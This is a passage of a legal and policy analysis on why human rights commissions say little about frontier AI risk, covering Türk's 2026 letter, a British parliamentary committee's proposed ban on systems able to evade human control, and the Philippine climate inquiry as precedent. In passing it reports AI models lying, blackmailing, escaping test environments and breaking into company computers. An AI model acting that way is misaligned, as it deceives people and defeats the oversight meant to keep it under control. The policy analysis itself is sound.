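Türk wrote that companies' voluntary measures were "nowhere near sufficient" to address the harms AI already causes or to prevent autonomous models from getting around human safeguards. Two days earlier, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had published an essay arguing for pacing AI development so that safeguards could keep up, and leaders at OpenAI, Google and xAI had agreed with him. Türk welcomed the proposal but insisted that governments also had to act, because no company should be able to decide by itself "which risks the world must accept".

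As background to the letter, UN News also mentioned the escapes that OpenAI and Anthropic had announced and the resignation of Jacob Coxon, a former Anthropic researcher who had warned that people building AI believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. It did not attribute these examples to Türk.

According to Global Issues, Türk said that unchecked AI development threatened the rights to life, food, privacy, health and security. Of these, GANHRI's members named only privacy when they summarised the threats they had seen. Their other examples, such as equality, due process and remedy, are mostly rights that a person can claim after an authority or a company has treated her badly, whereas a large enough disaster could deprive everyone of life, food and health at once.

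His methods were more familiar. Due diligence comes from the Guiding Principles, and GANHRI's members had asked developers for it in April. Incident reporting has a parallel in the EU's AI Act. The letter therefore mostly extends existing tools to a danger that rights bodies had seldom used them to address.

Events must partly explain why Türk took this step when the national institutions had not, since the Hugging Face incident happened after both his February interview and GANHRI's conference. By September, several heads of AI companies were also calling for caution, which made the subject less eccentric for a UN official. His position probably mattered too. A High Commissioner can give a speech in his own name without agreeing the wording with more than a hundred institutions, and no national statute limits him to the conduct of one government. Reuters reports that he had won a second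 four-year term in July despite opposition from Russia and the United States. That gave him time to pursue a new priority, though the United States hosts most of the companies he wrote about.

### The British parliamentary committee

The Joint Committee on Human Rights, made up of members of both houses of the British Parliament, is not a national human rights institution, but it works on the same law and chooses many of its own inquiries. It launched an inquiry into AI in July 2025 to find out whether existing law was enough to protect human rights. It received more than 70 written submissions and held ten sessions of oral evidence. The committee considered itself especially well placed because AI is a general-purpose technology and the committee's remit cuts across government, an argument that a national human rights institution could also make.

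Early in the inquiry, in autumn 2025, Lord Alton chaired a session at which the privacy group Big Brother Watch gave evidence, and he quoted Stephen Hawking and Geoffrey Hinton on the existential threats from AI. He thought their warnings explained why the inquiry mattered (Alton, 2025, *joint committee on human rights inquiry into artificial intelligence and human rights*).

On 17 December 2025 the committee questioned two American professors about the future of AI. Roman Yampolskiy, of the University of Louisville, studies AI safety, and Ethan Mollick, of the Wharton business school, studies AI's effects on work and education. According to the transcript, the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Uncorrected oral evidence* (2025), Alton opened by mentioning AI that could design new pathogens or break into computer systems, the standard examples of catastrophic misuse. The conversation soon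 turned to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human.

Yampolskiy told the committee that no company had explained how it would control such a system. He said existing models had lied, tried to escape and resorted to blackmail in tests, behaviour that Türk would cite nine months later. He gave AI about a 90% chance of reaching roughly human-level ability between 2027 and 2030, and thought superintelligence would likely follow soon after. He based the dates on prediction markets, in which people bet on future events.

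Sir Desmond Swayne, a Conservative MP, then asked about superintelligent AI, which rights bodies had rarely done. He had been sent a book arguing that it would kill everyone, and he called the right to life the most fundamental human right. He asked the witnesses to rate their concern on a scale of one to ten. Yampolskiy said "Eleven." Mollick said four or five, and later settled on five. He doubted that superintelligence was coming but told the committee not to let his score discourage it from listening to people who answered eleven.

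Mollick's main worry was that governments would keep making policy for the AI of a year or two earlier. He recalled that in 2022 some of the best forecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and people inside the field gave it 8%. Two companies' systems reached that standard in 2025. These underestimates suggest that a rights body cannot safely postpone a subject because most experts think it is distant, but they don't show that a forecast as bold as Yampolskiy's was right.

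Each witness could suggest two things for the committee to recommend. Yampolskiy wanted the government to declare uncontrolled superintelligence a threat to national security and to ban its development in Britain, ideally as part of an international agreement. Mollick asked for an advisory or regulatory body that kept up with the latest models, and for public investment in a few beneficial uses, such as teaching. Alton was struck by the comparison with chemical weapons, which most countries have agreed to ban.

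Seven weeks later, the committee heard from the chair of Britain's own human rights commission and asked her nothing about frontier risk. At its last session, on 25 February 2026, it questioned the AI minister and executives from Meta and Microsoft about subjects that included existential risk, according to Computer Weekly's *Transnational AI regulation needed to protect human rights in the UK*. Although the committee was willing to connect superintelligence with the right to life, its members seem to have regarded the danger as a matter for scientists, companies and ministers, and not to have expected a rights regulator to have a view on it.

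### The committee's report

The Joint Committee on Human Rights published its report on 14 September 2026, the same day that Türk sent his letter. Most of the report is about the harms that rights bodies usually discuss. The committee said it had focused on equality, privacy and the right to an effective remedy, and its examples include deepfake sexual images, the profiling of prisoners and software that flags workers for discipline without good reason.

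But one of the committee's recommendations goes further than anything the national institutions had proposed. The committee wanted an AI Bill that would prohibit some uses of AI outright and also ban "very powerful AI systems". *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the ban would cover developing or providing systems, such as artificial general intelligence and superintelligence, that risk causing widespread and very serious harm, including through "the capacity to evade effective human control". The committee gave very serious human rights risks as its reason. A public consultation would settle the precise list of banned practices.

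This is similar to what Yampolskiy had asked for, though the report may owe the idea to other witnesses too. The committee's wording is broader than his because it includes artificial general intelligence as well as superintelligence, but the ban would apply only to systems that pose a risk of very serious harm. The hardest question, left to the consultation, is how a regulator would judge whether a model still in development could evade human control. Existing tests may not be good enough for that.

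Unlike most rights guidance, the proposal applies to development. Such a law would not need a complainant or a protected ground. The new AI regulator that the committee also wanted would probably enforce it. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026) points out that existing regulators cannot test AI systems before release or stop a release they consider unacceptably dangerous. Developers work with the AI Security Institute only voluntarily. High-risk systems not covered by the ban would therefore need approval in advance.

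The committee gave its boldest proposal little publicity. Neither the report's summary nor the press release mentions superintelligence, and the press release's examples of what the law might ban are manipulation through subliminal techniques and misuse of biometric data. The committee's chair, Alex Sobel, said the issue was fundamentally about making sure people know when AI is used in decisions that affect them. The committee may have chosen this emphasis for tactical reasons, since a government is more likely to act on a familiar injustice, or most members may have cared more about such decisions.

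The table shows grades for the joint texts and those of Türk, his office and the committee. Grades based on a summary or a news account are less certain.

| Text | Basis for the grade | General-purpose models | Catastrophic misuse | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digital Readiness Toolkit, March 2026 | CADE's summary | Silent | Silent | Silent |
| GANHRI's outcome statement, April 2026 | Full draft | Silent | Silent | Silent |
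| UN office's report on due diligence, June 2026 | CADE's summary | Silent | Silent | Silent |
| Asia Pacific Forum's account of its AI session, September 2026 | Full text | Silent | Silent | Silent |
| Türk's speech, 7 September 2026 | Transcript | Recommends red lines and verification | Silent | Recommends the same measures |
| Türk's letter, 14 September 2026 | UN News's account | Recommends duties for frontier companies | Silent | Recommends the same duties |
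| British committee's report, 14 September 2026 | Summary, press release and Rijo's account | Recommends stricter duties for riskier models | Silent | Recommends a ban |

The column on catastrophic misuse is surprising because neither Türk nor the committee appears to have made a specific proposal about people who use AI to cause mass harm, even though the UN's scientific panel had firmer evidence on AI's hacking abilities than on much else and Alton had raised pathogens with his witnesses. The full letter and report may contain more. If they don't, the most likely reason is that the incidents of 2026 involved AI agents that broke out of test environments, and no comparable attack with an AI-designed weapon had drawn attention to misuse.

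### After 14 September

The British government had two months to reply to the committee. Privacy International's *PI seeks to inform inquiry of UK Joint Committee on Human Rights* reports that the deadline passed without any commitments. The campaign group, which had given evidence, joined other organisations in writing to the prime minister and the AI minister to protest. In 2024 an earlier British government said it would seek to legislate on the most powerful AI models, but no bill had appeared by October 2026, according to Rijo.

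GANHRI's statement and the Asia Pacific Forum's session both came before Türk's speech, so they are not evidence of how the national institutions responded to it. His speech gave those institutions no task on AI, and he addressed the letter to states and developers, so an institution that said nothing would not have been refusing a request.

Institutions that want to respond can build on some existing commitments and plans. In April GANHRI's members promised to improve their ability to assess AI, support a platform for exchanging experience on new technologies, and advise governments on AI laws. They also asked Türk's office for technical help to do this. The Asia Pacific Forum is preparing practical advice on AI for its members, although the September session that will feed into it was about using AI in office work.

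National institutions would find it harder to press Türk's main demand, that the countries hosting frontier companies regulate them. He identified the United States and China, neither of which has an accredited national institution that could take the demand to its government. Institutions elsewhere could ask their own governments to support the international part of his proposal, including common red lines.

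## Whether the remit requires the silence: the climate precedent and the arguments on both sides

In 2015 the Philippine Commission on Human Rights agreed to investigate whether some of the world's largest oil, coal and cement companies had violated Filipinos' rights by warming the climate. The country's constitution mentions only civil and political rights when it empowers the commission to investigate violations, and many of the companies did not operate in the Philippines. The inquiry is therefore a good test of whether founding laws necessarily prevent human rights institutions from addressing frontier risk.

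### The Philippine climate inquiry

The petitioners were 14 organisations, including Greenpeace Southeast Asia, and 18 individuals. They filed the petition two years after Typhoon Haiyan killed at least 6,000 people in the Philippines within hours of reaching land. They argued that companies as well as states must respect human rights, and asked the commission to hold the biggest investor-owned fossil fuel and cement producers accountable. The commission sent the petition to 47 companies, including Chevron, ExxonMobil and Shell.

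The Commission on Human Rights of the Philippines could easily have refused the climate petition. The Inter-American Commission on Human Rights had declined to consider a similar petition from the Inuit of North America, filed in 2005. The Philippine commission also lacked the money and staff for such a large case, according to its *National Inquiry on Climate Change Report* (2022). Some of the companies asked it to dismiss the petition, arguing that it was not a court, that climate change had nothing to do with civil and political rights, and that it had no authority over what they did in other countries.

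The commission replied that human rights depend on one another, so it could not examine civil and political rights separately from the rest. It added that climate change threatens the right to life, which is a civil and political right. On territory, it argued that no law prevented it from informing itself about events abroad that harmed Filipinos, as long as it respected other countries' laws. It claimed the power to inquire and make recommendations, and said explicitly that it was not claiming the power to judge or enforce.

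The commission could not compel companies abroad to attend, so it sent invitations instead of summonses. Only Cemex sent a lawyer to the preliminary conference, and he came to say that the company would not take part. In 2018 the commission held eight hearings in Manila, two in New York and two in London, and heard 65 witnesses. The companies chose not to cross-examine them, so the commission's panel asked the questions. GANHRI and the Asia Pacific Forum submitted a joint brief in support of the petitioners.

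The commission accepted the climate science in the reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses such research, without requiring further proof. For the companies' share of responsibility, it relied on a separate study that attributed 21.4% of the world's carbon emissions from fossil fuels and cement, up to 2016, to products these companies had sold.

The commission concluded that the industry had known of the danger since at least 1965. That year, scientific advisers warned the American president about carbon dioxide, and within days the head of the oil industry's trade association described the warning to its members. The commission also found that the companies had engaged in "willful obfuscation" of climate science. It cited research showing that ExxonMobil acknowledged in 80% of its internal documents that people were changing the climate,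 but expressed doubt in 80% of its newspaper advertisements.

None of this bound the companies. The University of Eastern Finland's *Historic inquiry holds the Carbon Majors accountable* notes that the commission can investigate and recommend but cannot compensate victims. The commission did argue that companies within Philippine jurisdiction could be compelled to carry out human rights due diligence, because the constitution makes generally accepted principles of international law part of domestic law, but a court or the legislature would have to agree. In Dialogue Earth's *Philippines inquiry finds carbon majors responsible for human rights breaches*, Carroll Muffett, who heads an environmental law centre that supported the petition, called the report a beginning for litigation. When that article appeared, this was the only case of its kind that anyone had brought to a national human rights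 institution.

### How well the comparison fits frontier AI

Frontier AI shares the features of the climate case that the companies raised as objections. Its developers are mostly abroad, the harm could cross any border, and much of it lies in the future. The people at risk have no contract with the developer and often cannot tell which product endangers them. By the same reasoning, a commission that can inquire into a foreign oil company's effect on the right to life could also inquire into a foreign AI developer's.

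But the climate petition concerned harm that people had already suffered. The commission met people in provinces that storms had struck, and could ask them what they had lost. No community has suffered an attack with an AI-designed pathogen or the loss of control of a powerful AI system. An inquiry into AI could hear from companies whose computers AI agents had broken into, as happened in July 2026, but that harm is far less serious than mass death.

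The scientific evidence differs even more. A commission can start from two reviews of AI risks, the *International AI Safety Report* and the UN scientific panel's, much as the Philippine commission started from the IPCC's. However, the science of catastrophic misuse and loss of control is far less settled than that of climate change. The 21.4% figure has no equivalent for AI, because nobody can divide up responsibility for a harm that has not occurred. If an attack did occur, it might be easier to trace to one model than a typhoon is to one oil company, but by then it would be too late to prevent it.

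Greenpeace and its allies also did much of the work by naming the companies, finding witnesses and submitting internal industry documents. No comparable petition on frontier AI appears to have reached a national institution. This difference matters a good deal in practice, but it is not a legal one, and campaigners could remove it by writing such a petition.

Speed is also a problem. The inquiry took more than six years from petition to report, and its main findings were still useful because carbon dioxide stays in the air and the companies were still selling the same fuels. A commission that spent six years examining a frontier model would report on a product its developer had long ago replaced. The commission would do better to examine how companies and governments decide whether a model is safe enough to release.

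### The duty to protect life

In its report, the Philippine commission supported its reading of the right to life with the UN Human Rights Committee's *General comment No. 36*, adopted in 2018, three years after the commission accepted the petition. The committee's independent experts monitor how states apply the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, and its general comments explain what the treaty requires. The comments do not bind states as the treaty does, but courts and rights institutions often rely on them.

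According to the committee, states must protect people against "reasonably foreseeable threats" to life, including threats from private persons and companies. A state can breach this duty even if nobody dies. The duty can therefore apply to a dangerous model that has not yet harmed anyone, whereas a discrimination complaint about the model would fail without a victim. States must also ensure that activities on their territory, including those of companies based there, do not foreseeably endanger people abroad. For frontier AI, that part of the duty would fall mainly on the United States, which has ratified the Covenant. China has signed but not ratified it.

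The only AI the committee discussed was autonomous weapons, which it thought states should not develop unless they could establish that using them would be lawful. But two other passages cover much of catastrophic misuse. States must take all necessary measures to prevent non-state actors from acquiring weapons of mass destruction. They should also, when necessary, make disaster plans for "massive cyberattacks resulting in disruption of essential services". If a chatbot gave a terrorist effective help with a biological weapon, AI would be a new means of causing a harm that states already have a duty to prevent.

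No similar passage covers loss of control, so the legal argument there has to rest on the general words about foreseeable threats and is weaker than it is for misuse. This is awkward because the UN human rights chief and the British parliamentary committee both concentrated on loss of control in September 2026.

The committee also described environmental degradation, climate change and unsustainable development as among the gravest threats to the ability of "present and future generations" to enjoy the right to life, and asked states to pay due regard to the precautionary approach. This gives a commission a reason to consider people not yet born, but it does not give those people a way to complain. National courts have sometimes provided one. In a 1993 case that the Commission on Human Rights of the Philippines cites, the country's Supreme Court let children sue over logging on behalf of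 future generations.

That idea could extend to AI harms that later generations would live with, such as an engineered epidemic that left them poorer and less safe. It is harder to apply if an AI system caused human extinction, because there would be no later generations whose rights it had violated. A commission can avoid this problem by relying on the right to life of people now alive, who would die in the same disaster.

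*Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (Druzin, Boute and Ramsden, 2025) makes the fullest legal argument for extending these texts to extreme AI risk. It starts from the precautionary principle, under which a lack of full scientific certainty does not excuse delay when there is a threat of serious or irreversible harm. States adopted an influential version of the principle for the environment in 1992, and later treaties applied it to chemicals and biotechnology. The paper concludes that it is now a general principle of international law and that, together with the right to life, it obliges states to regulate AI because of the risk of extinction.

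They also use human rights cases to answer likely objections. A threat to life can have a natural cause, since the European Court of Human Rights has held that a natural disaster can trigger the state's duty. It can also be years away, since the UN committee has considered threats from sea-level rise 10 to 15 years ahead. In a footnote, they list the Australian commission's 2021 report among the initiatives that address narrower AI risks but not this one.

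The argument is weakest where it extends precaution beyond the environment and public health. A World Trade Organization panel noted in 2006 that no international court had authoritatively recognised precaution as a general principle of international law, and the UN committee endorsed it only in its paragraph on the environment. The European Court has also used a stricter test in a policing case, asking whether the authorities knew or should have known of a "real and immediate risk" to particular people. Druzin and colleagues reply that such a test would make human rights law much less useful against grave but uncertain dangers. That is a good reason to want a looser test, but it does not prove that courts have adopted one for AI.

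### Whether a commission can judge what is foreseeable

A threat must be more than imaginable to be reasonably foreseeable, and a commission staffed mainly by lawyers may be unable to tell whether a danger meets that standard. The developers hold most of the test results. Outside experts disagree, and a commission has no obvious way to choose between them. Druzin and colleagues cite a 2022 survey in which more than a third of AI researchers thought AI could cause a catastrophe at least as bad as all-out nuclear war. The survey is evidence that the worry was common among people who knew the field, but a commission would deserve criticism for treating it as the same kind of evidence as a temperature record.

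However, a commission can ask whether the government has estimated the risk, and need not produce its own estimate. In a case against Romania, the European Court of Human Rights found a violation partly because the authorities had not seriously assessed an industrial risk or informed the public. The European Union's courts similarly expect authorities to use the most recent research when they assess risks from new products. Rights institutions already review whether the police investigated a death properly, without being expected to do the forensic work themselves.

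This approach would let a commission ask which official is responsible for assessing frontier models, what information developers must give that official, and what the public learns. Most of the answers would not depend on who is right about the risk of extinction. The UN committee also requires only reasonable measures that do not place "disproportionate burdens" on the state, so a government could reply that it had considered a remote danger and decided to spend its money elsewhere. The commission could then examine the government's reasoning, which it cannot do if nobody has asked for it.

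### Five explanations for the silence

If the law does not require the silence, the silence must have another cause. The table sets out five possible explanations, which could all be true at once.

| Explanation | What it predicts | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Legal remit | Institutions with broad mandates address frontier risk, and those with narrow ones do not | An institution with a narrow mandate takes up a similar danger, or one with a broad mandate stays silent |
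| Flow of complaints | Institutions write about what people bring to them | They write about harms that nobody has complained of |
| Money and expertise | They name frontier risk but do not analyse it, and better-funded institutions do more | They analyse other difficult technologies, or omit even a mention |
| Priority for present harms | They leave out speculative dangers of every kind, and some explain why | They write about other speculative dangers |
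| Other bodies do the work | They fall silent once an AI security institute exists, and refer the subject to it | They were silent before it existed, or cover other subjects that have their own regulator |

Legal remit is the weakest explanation for what institutions write. The Philippine commission investigated the oil companies under the same constitution that applied when it commented on AI bills in 2025, yet its two summaries of those comments contain nothing on frontier risk. The Australian and British commissions can advise on any human right but have said very little about frontier risk. Remit does explain why none of the commissions could order a developer to withdraw a model, but lacking that power does not prevent them from writing about the risk.

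The obvious difference between the two Philippine cases is that somebody filed a petition in the first. Complaints also explain why guidance concentrates on hiring software and welfare fraud. But institutions can address an issue without a complaint. The Australian commission wrote about brain implants and autonomous weapons without a complainant, and GANHRI's members adopted a joint statement on climate change in December 2020. A government request does not guarantee that an institution will address an issue, as the Australian submission of October 2024 on binding AI rules showed.

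A shortage of money and experts is a good explanation for the lack of detailed work on frontier models, but a poor one for the lack of even a single sentence about them. In its *Submission to the United Nations Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026), which is only a few pages long, the Institute for Human Rights and Business (IHRB), a non-governmental research group, warned of large-scale harm from accidents, "malicious use, or loss of control" and also covered discrimination, surveillance and remedy. GANHRI's draft statement, from only a month earlier, mentions none of those large-scale dangers. However, IHRB did not have to agree its wording with other institutions, and that may matter more than expertise. The climate inquiry also suggests that outsiders will supply much of the technical knowledge if a commission opens a process for them to contribute.

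It is harder to test whether commissions are silent because they think present harms should come first, since every other explanation also predicts silence. The Australian commission came closest to stating this view openly in 2021, when it set aside "speculative" forms of AI. Two years later it was discussing mind control, so it had no general rule against speculation. IHRB's writing suggests that an organisation can change its emphasis without abandoning its earlier concerns. Its *Existential risk or tool for inclusive prosperity* (2023) opened with the fear of uncontrolled AI and soon turned to disinformation, privacy, bias and jobs. By 2026 the institute was asking for measures on both kinds of risk.

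The idea that commissions leave frontier risk to specialist bodies fits the British evidence fairly well, since members of Parliament raised the AI Security Institute with other regulators and not with the human rights commission. But the Australian report of 2021 and the French opinion of 2022 contained just as little about frontier risk, and both came before Britain created its institute in 2023. Rights institutions also often write about privacy, although most of their countries have a data protection authority. The explanation would be more convincing if commissions had explicitly referred the subject to a safety institute, but the documents graded earlier contain no clear example of this.

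Complaints and expertise together therefore explain more than the other three, probably because a good petition supplies both. Campaigners could test this fairly directly by bringing a commission a well-prepared petition about a frontier developer, with witnesses and documents. If the commission still refused, saying that the subject lay outside its mandate or could wait, the explanations from remit and from present harms would look much stronger.

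### The case for keeping to discrimination and due process

Explaining the silence does not settle whether it is a mistake. Some of the best support for the view that it is not comes from Yuval Shany, a former member of the UN Human Rights Committee. He knows the right to life well, having presented drafts of General Comment 36 on that right as the committee's rapporteur (UN Human Rights Committee, 2018). Yet most of the AI problems he sets out to map in *The Need for and Feasibility of an International AI Bill of Human Rights* (Shany, 2025) are ones the commissions already work on, such as data protection, bias, transparency and accountability. His examples of a "catastrophic" mistake by AI are surgery on the wrong organ and giving away everything a person owns.

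Shany describes two worries that would support commissions leaving frontier risk alone, though he does not tell them to do so. Many people in human rights work fear "rights inflation", in which each new claim makes the existing ones count for less. Shany is also concerned about overloading norms written for other purposes. A commission gets its authority from applying established standards to facts it can check. If it began making claims about the probability of human extinction, a minister who disliked its findings on welfare software would have an excuse to ignore those too.

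Another argument for leaving frontier risk to others is that dozens of laboratories, institutes and companies now study whether models can help to make weapons, while a mother whose application a program has rejected has far fewer places to turn for help. Any time a commission's lawyer spends on biosecurity is time taken from cases like hers. This is a serious argument for a commission whose budget has not risen since 2012, as in Britain.

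Those who want commissions to do more can answer part of this objection. The right to life is among the oldest human rights, so applying it to a new danger does not lengthen the list of rights. Shany himself thinks that enforcement centred on individual victims is "largely ineffective" for many of AI's harms, because they are dispersed and hard to see. If he is right, commissions need to get better at acting without a complainant even on bias, and they could use the same skills on frontier risk. Scarce time is still a strong reason not to hold a six-year inquiry, but it is hardly a reason to leave a paragraph on frontier risk out of a submission that the commission is writing anyway.

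### The case for going further

Druzin and colleagues argue about what states must do. Applying their argument to commissions requires a further premise, clear from the Paris Principles, that a commission's job includes telling its government when it is neglecting a human rights duty. On this view, a commission that advises on AI but leaves out the right to life gives the government an incomplete account of its obligations, and the omission matters most where harm would be irreversible.

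Shany also describes a gap that rights institutions could help to fill. Most international texts on AI and human rights set out only broad principles, while the detailed rules tend not to use the language of rights. Safety frameworks for frontier models, for example, cover capability thresholds and safeguards but seldom address the state's duties to the people who would die if the safeguards failed.

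The critics whom Druzin and colleagues quote would object to the premise. McGinnis opposes regulating AI over existential risk until regulators know more. He contrasts AI's certain benefits with dangers on which there is no consensus. Castro and McLaughlin warn that precaution leads to unnecessary barriers and discourages people from adopting useful technology. For a human rights institution, this objection concerns rights as well as economics, since better medical diagnosis protects the right to life.

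Druzin and colleagues respond by citing Cass Sunstein, a legal scholar known for criticising the precautionary principle. Sunstein accepts that governments should allow a large margin of safety when a catastrophe is possible and nobody can assign it a probability, provided they choose the cheapest effective measures. This is a reasonable answer to McGinnis, who would wait for knowledge that may arrive only with the disaster. However, it supports cheap precautions much better than expensive ones. A duty to report dangerous incidents is easy to defend on these terms, but a ban on developing superintelligence would need a stronger argument because it might forgo large benefits.

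A more practical objection is that a commission's statements might achieve nothing. The Philippine commission could not get the oil companies to answer questions, and an AI developer abroad could ignore it just as easily. Its supporters can reply that it still put a large body of evidence on the public record and expected courts to use its findings. AI developers may also be more willing to talk than oil companies were, since several of their leaders have publicly asked for regulation. A commission could find out with little effort by inviting them to a hearing.

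### Steps within existing powers

A commission that accepted only the weaker version of this case could begin by using a paragraph in the reports it already sends to the UN to ask whether the government has a plan for an AI-assisted attack on hospitals or the electricity supply. It could cite General Comment 36 for the duty to prepare. The Commission on Human Rights of the Philippines gave other institutions similar advice on climate change. It recommended that they use UN reviews to monitor governments and that they keep in regular contact with scientists.

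Incident reporting is another suitable subject. IHRB wants companies to disclose incidents under a mandatory scheme, and to disclose risks before they deploy a system. A commission could advise parliament on the parts it understands best, which are who receives the reports, when the public learns of them and how people who were harmed find out. It could also ask that reports cover serious near misses, since the UN committee holds that a threat to life can matter even if nobody dies. A scheme that counted only injuries would have missed an AI agent that escaped from its test environment and did no damage.

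Commissions are also well placed to advise on whistleblowers. An engineer who reports that her employer is about to release a dangerous model may face dismissal or a lawsuit over a confidentiality agreement. Any institution that handles employment complaints is familiar with retaliation at work, and can advise on it without taking a view on how likely a catastrophe is. The commission could recommend that the law protect staff, including contractors, who report a serious danger to a regulator in good faith, and that it override agreements that forbid such reports. The effect would be small in a country where no frontier developer is based, though some of the large companies employ people in many countries.

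Finally, a commission could examine how safety measures themselves affect rights. A developer looking for users who are planning an attack has to read conversations, some about illness or politics. If it limits its most capable models to approved customers, it may shut out researchers because of their nationality. A commission could say what notice and appeal the people affected should have. This is ordinary work on privacy, discrimination and due process, and doing it well would require the commission's staff to learn what the measures are meant to prevent.
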